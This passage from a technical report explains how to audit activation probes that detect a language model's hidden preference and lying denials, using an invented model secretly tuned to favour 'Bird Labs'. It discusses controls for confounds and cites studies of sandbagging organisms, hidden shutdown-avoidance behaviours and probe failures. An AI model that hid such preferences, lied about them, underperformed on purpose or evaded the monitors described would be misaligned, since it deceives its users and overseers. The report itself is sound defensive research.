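A real probe will often respond to both layout and content. Suppose, as an invented example, that GPU questions score an average of 9 in multiple choice and 5 in chat, while cleaning questions score 6 and 2. GPU questions then score 3 points higher than cleaning questions in either layout, and multiple choice adds 4 points to both. A threshold of 5.5, halfway between the highest and lowest averages, would flag the cleaning questions in multiple choice and miss the GPU questions in chat. The flags alone would suggest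 that the probe responds only to layout, even though its scores also differ by content. The auditor should therefore calculate the AUROC separately within each layout.

Before interpreting the probe's scores, the auditor has to check whether the model favours Bird Labs in each set of prompts. Hollinsworth and colleagues confirmed the steering on their own GPU questions, but the model might not favour Bird Labs when it has to answer with a single letter. If it doesn't, a low score on those prompts is correct, and counting it as a miss would mistake a labelling error for a probe error.

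The auditor should also balance the order of the options, as Mazeika and colleagues did by asking each question in both orders. With four providers, four orders are enough to put each provider in every position once. The auditor should still check the results for each order separately, because a model that always answers "A" will choose every provider equally often on average, as an indifferent model would.

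Position affects the activations too. When Gilg and colleagues copied Gemma's activations from one two-task prompt to another, the copied activations carried some information about which slot to choose. Renaming the options from "Task A" and "Task B" to "Task 1" and "Task 2" reduced the rate of flipped choices only from about 84% to 75%, so changing the labels is no substitute for balancing the order. Kirin also warns that tests on pairs can make a probe look better than it is in ways that the standard checks miss.

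Devbunova's experiment suggests two further precautions. The auditor should match lengths across all four sets. If a language model does the rewriting, it should rewrite the chat versions as well, so that its style isn't a clue to the label.

The most demanding step is to hold out whole formats. The auditor fits the probe on chat and multiple-choice prompts, then tests it on formats that weren't in the training data, such as emails, forms, tables or requests from another program. A random split of the prompts isn't enough, because every format in the test data would also be in the training data.

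Each held-out format counts as one test, however many prompts it contains. If the probe works on three formats out of three, the 95% upper limit on the share of formats where it fails is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. If it works on ten out of ten, the limit is 26%. Both limits optimistically assume that the auditor's formats are a random sample of those the model will receive.

### Comparing "Yes" with "No"

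Auditors can also remove some effects of format from the score itself by using the contrast score from Hollinsworth and colleagues, which is the probe's score with "Yes" filled in as the answer to "Did you respond truthfully?" minus its score with "No". For a linear probe it equals

w·h_Yes + b − (w·h_No + b) = w·(h_Yes − h_No)

so the bias cancels, along with anything else that adds the same amount to both scores. Suppose a lie in a chat layout scores 5 with "Yes" and 1 with "No", while an honest reply scores 2 and 3. (These scores are invented.) The contrasts are 4 and −1. If a multiple-choice layout adds 6 to every score, an honest reply with "Yes" scores 8 there, more than the lie in chat. Its contrast is still −1.

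Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use the equivalent for a probe that outputs probabilities. They take the probability p that the probe gives a statement followed by "Yes" and combine it with the one for the same statement followed by "No":

½ × [p(Yes) + 1 − p(No)]

The subtraction fails when a layout affects the two answers differently. After a series of multiple-choice questions, for instance, "Yes" might be a less usual reply than "No". If the layout adds 6 to the score for "Yes" but only 3 to the score for "No", every contrast rises by 3. An honest reply then gets 2 instead of −1, and may cross a threshold set on chat prompts.

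Asking the opposite question as well can help separate the effect of truthfulness from the effect of the prompt's layout. "Did you respond truthfully?" gives a contrast of t + b, where t is the part that depends on whether the reply was truthful and b is the part that comes from the layout's effect on the word "Yes". "Did you respond untruthfully?" should give −t + b, so half the difference between the two contrasts is t. This works only if the layout's effect is the same for both questions, which the auditor can check on replies known to be honest.

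Sadiekh and colleagues test their probes with opposites in a similar way, using pairs of harmful and safe statements. They multiply the probabilities that the probe gives to the two statements when "Yes" follows each, do the same for "No", and add the products. If the probe gives 0.85 and 0.88 to two opposite statements with "Yes", and the remaining 0.15 and 0.12 with "No", the total is a high 0.77 because the probe favors "Yes" for both. Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.14 with "Yes" give a total of only 0.20.

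In some of their pairs, the safe statement is the harmful one with "not" inserted, so a probe could separate the two just by detecting an extra word. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". Among the 16 models they examined, this worsened the results on those where the probe had seemed to follow the meaning, as expected. It did not worsen them on others, which suggests that the negation had contributed little there. An auditor could run the same control by replacing "not" in "You do not favour Bird Labs".

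## Which controls separate a preference from other things a probe can read?

An auditor's positive and negative examples can differ in more than layout. GPU questions have their own vocabulary, the enterprise tier has its own line in the system prompt, and training a model to favour Bird Labs exposes it to a lot of text about Bird Labs. A probe could fit its labels using any of these differences. Each needs a different control, and a probe that passes one can easily fail another.

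### Topic and wording

The usual control for topic is a text-only baseline, such as the text encoder Gilg and colleagues compared with their probes. A probe's lead over such a baseline is less impressive if the baseline is weak.

*Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compares several baselines with a probe that predicts where a language model is sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems.

| Predictor | AUROC |
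|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.480 |
| Classifier on the model's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| Word frequencies | about 0.65 |
| Checking the model with two queries | 0.668 |
| The model's uncertainty about its answer | 0.727 |
| Probe on activations | 0.760 |

The probe seems clearly better than word frequencies, but its lead over uncertainty, which requires only output probabilities, is 0.033 (95% interval −0.074 to +0.141). At a 10% false-positive rate, the probe missed 71% of the sensitive cases and uncertainty missed 64%. Adding activations to a model that combined the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the interval for this gain just includes zero. Part of the gain also comes from a weak starting point, because the combined model without activations did worse than uncertainty alone.

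The judge did no better than chance, which is a good reason not to use a judge as the only baseline. Another reason is that text can contain evidence a prompted classifier overlooks, as the title of *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) indicates.

Whether activations improve on a text-based monitor also depends on the property being detected. When Gao added activations to a text-based monitor for refusals, detection at the 5% threshold rose from 61% to 72%, and the interval for the gain was 8 to 14 percentage points. On the agent facing planted instructions, the combined monitor caught one of 38 cases and the text-based monitor caught two. If a probe beats its baseline on one property, we therefore can't assume it will do so on another.

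Held-out topics test whether the probe has memorised a list of subjects. Gilg and colleagues ran this test for open preferences by leaving out one topic at a time. For denials, the question set from Cooney and colleagues allows a stricter version. It has 40 questions about each of four hidden behaviours, and when one model lies in answer to a question, the other three can answer it honestly. An auditor can therefore ask different models the same question. A probe that reads only topics would give the question the same score each time.

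Individual words can also reveal the label. According to *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious intent reached an AUROC of 1.0, then fell below 0.10 when the researchers removed highly predictive words. This is strong evidence that the probes relied on those words. But a probe with no usable signal would score about 0.5. A score below 0.10 means that the *benign* prompt ranked higher in more than 90% of benign-malicious pairs, so the edited prompts must still differ systematically. Perhaps removing the suspicious words made the malicious prompts look more innocent than the benign ones.

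The same study also used pairs of prompts that share a vocabulary but differ in intent, which leaves the text intact. For Bird Labs, an auditor could have the model answer "Why is Bird Labs better than Acme?" and "Why is Acme better than Bird Labs?", where Acme is any rival. The two questions contain exactly the same words, so word counts can't separate them.

### Clues that state the behaviour

Researchers often get a model to behave badly by telling it to. The prompt then contains an instruction such as "do badly on this test", and the model may repeat its plan to do so in its reasoning. A probe that reads those tokens can flag the behaviour without detecting anything hidden.

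*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The researchers compared each probe's performance before and after filtering out text that gave the behaviour away, such as system prompts and written reasoning. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting.

Deleting an instruction can remove the behaviour it caused, leaving nothing for the probe to detect. The researchers therefore trained model organisms that show the behaviour without stating it. The last two columns below are estimates from the equal-width bell-curve formula at a 5% false-positive rate.

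| Behaviour | AUROC, unfiltered tests | AUROC, silent organisms | Caught, unfiltered | Caught, silent organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.74 | 0.58 | 23% | 9% |
| Sandbagging | 0.89 | 0.51 | 54% | 5% |

On the sandbagging organism, the probe was about as good as flagging 5% of cases at random.

There is good evidence that text inflated the unfiltered scores, but the evidence that probes can't detect unstated behaviour is weaker, because the comparison changes the model as well as the text. A model organism might underperform without representing that it is doing so. One clear counterexample is the axial probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues, which still separated the Bird Labs model's lies from another model's honest denials almost perfectly after the reasoning was deleted. They had also removed some easy clues from the training data, for instance by balancing the length of the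 transcripts and the number of messages. Where a model had written its own lies, they added replies it hadn't written, so that the probe couldn't identify a lie by its authorship.

To remove clues, an auditor should delete their text and rerun the model. Ignoring the activations at those tokens isn't enough, because activations at later tokens can contain information copied from them.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, show that a perfect score can be uninformative when the text states the answer. They fitted probes on six models to tell apart sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and similar pairs for race, religion and age. The AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and attribute. When only 30% of the sentences contained a marker of the attribute, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73.

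Their theory predicts most of that fall. Suppose a share α of sentences have a marker, and markers are easy to read. A random pair of sentences, one from each group, has no marker in either with probability (1 − α)², and then the probe has to guess. In all other pairs, the marked sentence is enough to get the order right. So the best possible value is

AUROC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

At α = 0.3 this is 0.755, a little above what they measured. Both tests used the same models and differed only in the share of marked text, so neither figure measures how biased a model is. A low score can be equally uninformative. Hai and Li calculate that with 300 sentences, a probe can't reliably beat chance unless at least 5% or 6% of them contain a marker. They recommend reporting an audit below that threshold as underpowered, rather than calling the model unbiased.

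Deleting explicit markers, such as names or gender words, doesn't always remove the information a probe can use. Hai and Li trained a gender probe only on sentences with gender words, then applied it to sentences about occupations that contained no such words. It distinguished male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.87. Similarly, a probe might recognise Bird Labs from a description of its services after an auditor deletes its name.

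The Bird Labs model has a clue that the auditor can't delete, because the line naming the customer's tier is what switches the preference on. The solution is to cross tier with topic, as with layout, and score all four combinations. (These averages are invented.)

| Prompt | Probe that adds up tier and topic | Probe that reads the preference |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, GPU | 8 | 8 |
| Enterprise, cleaning | 5 | 1 |
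| Free, GPU | 4 | 1 |
| Free, cleaning | 1 | 1 |

A threshold of 6.5 makes both probes look perfect, but only the second responds to the combination of GPUs and tier, which is the only place the favouritism exists. For the first probe, switching from cleaning to GPUs adds 3 points on either tier, so the difference between those gaps is (8 − 5) − (4 − 1) = 0. For the second, the difference is (8 − 1) − (1 − 1) = 7.

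### Do activations add anything to the text?

There is a theoretical argument that they can't. Gao states it as follows. Let O be everything an observer can see, Y the property of interest, and A the activations. If the model computes A from O by a fixed rule, then

I(Y; A | O) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the amount that learning A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows O. The proof is that anyone who knows O also knows A, so any rule that uses A can be rewritten as one that uses O.

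This seems right for a property of the text itself, such as whether a request is harmful. The language model has already interpreted the request, so a probe may beat a text classifier and can be very useful. But a good enough reader of the text would do at least as well as the probe.

A hidden preference differs because it is a property of the weights. The activations depend on both the text and the weights, so an auditor who doesn't know what the weights encode can learn something about it from the activations. Suppose a lying model and an honest one would give the same denial, and the auditor sees a denial that is equally likely to have come from either. Identifying the source takes 1 bit of information, and the text provides none. A probe that flags 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials, as the axial probe did, provides about 0.74 bits.

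This is consistent with Gao, who requires a claim to state any information that O omits. Here O omits the meaning of the weights. If O included the weights and the auditor could reason about them without limit, the activations would again add nothing. Probes are useful to an auditor who has the weights but can't work out what they do.

Behaviour also provides information about the weights. An auditor who had seen the Bird Labs model's recommendations to enterprise customers would have reason to doubt its denial even without a probe. If a probe beats a classifier that reads only the denial, we learn only that the denial was uninformative, so a fair baseline should also get the model's answers to other prompts.

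### Chance and the researcher's own choices

Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole procedure shows how well a probe does when there is nothing to learn. If b of B shuffled runs match or beat the real result, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B)

With 19 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05, and a p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999. Each shuffled run has to repeat every step, including the choice of layer. Otherwise, the search improves the real result but not the shuffled results it is compared with.

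Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a more demanding test. They were studying probes for parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe could learn these tags only by memorising words, and what it memorised would carry over to new sentences. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control:

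| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was slightly more accurate, but it could learn almost any tagging, so its score was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right.

An auditor can adapt this to companies. If the auditor labels text about Bird Labs as positive and text about its rivals as negative, a probe could succeed by recognising the name. As a control, the auditor can fit a second probe in the same way for a company the model doesn't favour. If that probe works equally well, name recognition is enough to explain the original result.

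Low selectivity can come from the model's representations rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, although its other tests had suggested the method was highly selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to Hewitt and Liang's assumption that a model's representations can't contain the answer to a random task. If the representations identify each word, the answer may be easy to recover from them.

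A probe that detects GPU questions rather than a preference would easily show high selectivity, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to the topic as well as to the preference. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets high selectivity as showing that the representation genuinely encodes the target property, which is too strong.

The remedy is to shuffle labels only among examples that share the suspected clue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states, copied from a model's written reasoning, would help it recover an answer. Early states helped more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserved the link between position and success. All 50 probes in the main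 analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on the other. An auditor could likewise shuffle labels within each topic.

Hai and Li checked their whole testing procedure on random numbers that contained no information about the labels. A test with a nominal 5% error rate should have reported a signal 5% of the time.

| Treatment of five repeated splits of the same data | False-positive rate |
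|---|---|
| As five independent results | 22–37% |
| As one result | 7–11% |
| As one result, with a 40% wider allowance for noise | 2–4% |

The first error is the same as counting many prompts to one model as many models. The second, less obvious error comes from cross-validation, where each part of the data takes a turn as the test set. The probes therefore share training labels, and their errors are correlated. The middle method had an 83% to 95% chance of at least one false positive across 24 tests. When the data contained duplicates, even the corrected test gave false positives 12% of the time.

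Near-duplicates, like exact duplicates, should stay in the same part of a data split. Hai and Li first kept all versions of a sentence together, then tried a purely random split. The random split raised the AUROC by at most 0.011, probably because their design paired every context with every marker, a balance that ordinary data lacks. They suggest using the gap between the two kinds of split as an easy measure of leakage.

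Choosing the best-scoring layer can also make a useless probe look informative. With 50 positive and 50 negative test cases, the AUROC of a useless probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.058. The highest AUROC among 20 independent useless probes would average about 0.61. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller, and choosing the layer on separate data removes it. Searching across layers can still improve a probe. Hai and Li found that the best layer beat the last one by 0.009 to 0.060 when markers were sparse, and that the best layer varied by model and attribute.

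Comparing a probe with random directions shows whether a signal is so large that almost any direction would find it, as in Anthropic's sleeper agents. This is an easy test to pass, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model represents. Directions from probes fitted to shuffled labels, or to an unrelated property such as formality, are a harder comparison.

### What any fine-tuning would do

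Fine-tuning changes a model's activations, whatever the training data contains. If a suspect model scores higher on a probe than the original, the probe may have detected only the fine-tuning.

The first control is to run the same probe on the original model. The second is to run it on a copy trained on similar but harmless data. For Bird Labs, the harmless data should mention the company as often as the real training data did, for example in even-handed comparisons of GPU providers. A copy trained on recipes would control for fine-tuning in general but not for familiarity with the company. Suppose the average probe scores are as follows. (The scores are invented.)

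| Model | Denial of favouring Bird Labs | Denials of other goals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Original | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Harmless copy | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Compared with the original alone, the suspect has an unexplained gap of 4.5 points. Familiarity with the company accounts for 2.5 of those points, leaving 2 unexplained. If the harmless copy had a gap of 5, the score would be no evidence of a preference.

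*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* uses matched pairs of this kind, although it doesn't use probes. The researchers took five organisms, with hidden behaviours such as laziness and avoiding shutdown, and a control for each. They trained both members of each pair on examples of the misbehaviour, changing only 5% of the parameters. In all five pairs, the organism learned broad misbehaviour faster than its control, which provided the baseline for judging its speed.

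An auditor of a released model usually doesn't have its training data and can't make such a precise match. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, offer a substitute. They take a public model and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on a small set of benign texts. For each new prompt x, they then measure the remaining difference:

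residual(x) = size of [h_suspect(x) − h_reference(x)]

The reference model learns the general effects of the suspect's fine-tuning but not the hidden behaviour, because benign texts rarely trigger it. The residual should therefore be large on trigger prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues report that it is also large on prompts with related meanings, which helps when the auditor doesn't know the exact trigger. But a large residual can have an innocent cause. If someone had openly trained the suspect to be an expert on GPU prices and the benign texts didn't cover that subject, the residual could also be large on GPU questions.

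### Does the model use what the probe reads?

All the controls so far concern prediction, but a probe can also read information that the model never uses when it chooses.

Steering the model along a direction, and comparing the effect with that of random directions of the same size, tests whether the direction is enough to change the model's choices. Removing the direction tests whether those choices depend on it. On Gemma, the preference vector from Gilg and colleagues passed the first test but not the second.

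A toy example shows how a direction can predict and steer a model's recommendation even though removing it has no effect. Suppose the model has two activations. The first is its leaning towards Bird Labs, which determines its recommendation, and the second is how formal the message sounds, which doesn't affect the recommendation. In the auditor's examples, positive cases average (1, 3) and negative cases average (0, 0), because enterprise customers write more formally. The difference of means is w = (1, 3).

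- The probe predicts well, mostly by reading formality.
- Adding w raises the leaning by 1, which is as much as the preference itself does, so steering works.
- An informal message that triggers the preference gives (1, 0). Removing the component along w leaves (0.9, −0.3), so 90% of the leaning survives and the model still recommends Bird Labs.

In one practitioner's 2026 experiments on refusal and sycophancy, every direction could steer its model, but removing some of them didn't reduce the behaviour. Neither difference of means nor regression was reliably the better way to find a direction. These are one person's results on two behaviours, so they are weak evidence of how often removing a direction that steers a model fails to reduce the behaviour.

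A failed removal is also ambiguous, because later layers may restore what the auditor deleted even if the model doesn't rely on other directions. A successful removal can mislead if it works by damaging the model. The auditor should check that answers to unrelated questions stay the same, and should compare the result with the effect of removing random directions that account for a similar amount of the variation in the activations.

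A direction that passes both tests may still not be a preference. Adding a direction for the name "Bird Labs" would make the model mention the company more, which would look like favouritism on any question about which provider to choose. The auditor can check for this by asking which provider is *worst*. Adding the direction should make the model answer "Bird Labs" less often if it represents a preference for the company, and more often if it represents only the name.

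Cooney and colleagues point out that a detector can be useful in an audit even if it detects something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour. A probe that reads a direction the model doesn't use can still justify an alarm, but it is poor evidence of what the model prefers, and it may stop working when the correlation changes.

### An order for testing the Bird Labs model

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a high probe score on enterprise customers' GPU questions reflects a preference for Bird Labs. The auditor would start with the steps they can't redo, then run tests that take little effort and could answer the question, and leave training and interventions for last.

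1. Divide the prompts by customer scenario before scoring anything. Keep the enterprise and free versions of a scenario, and all its paraphrases, on the same side, and set one side aside for the final test.
2. Choose the layer, token position, wording and threshold on the other side, and write them down.
3. Delete the reasoning and any text that states the goal, run the model again, and count its recommendations. If it no longer favours Bird Labs, there are no positive cases left to detect.
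4. Score every combination of tier and topic. If moving from cleaning to GPUs adds as much on the free tier as on the enterprise tier, the probe isn't tracking the preference.
5. Fit word counts and a strong text encoder to the same labels. For denials, add the model's own answer probabilities. Report the probe's lead over the best of these with an interval. If the interval includes zero, the auditor can claim that the probe predicts, but not that it adds anything.
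6. Repeat the whole procedure at least 99 times with labels shuffled within each topic. Then put other companies in Bird Labs' place. If the probe finds a "favourite" among companies that the model treats equally, it is probably reading names.
7. Run the unchanged probe on the original Qwen model and on a copy trained on even-handed comparisons that mention Bird Labs equally often. Only the part of the score that neither model reproduces counts towards a hidden preference.
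8. Add and remove the direction on new GPU questions, including some that ask for the worst provider, and do the same with the comparison directions. If only steering works, the auditor can say that the direction influences the choice, but not that the model depends on it.
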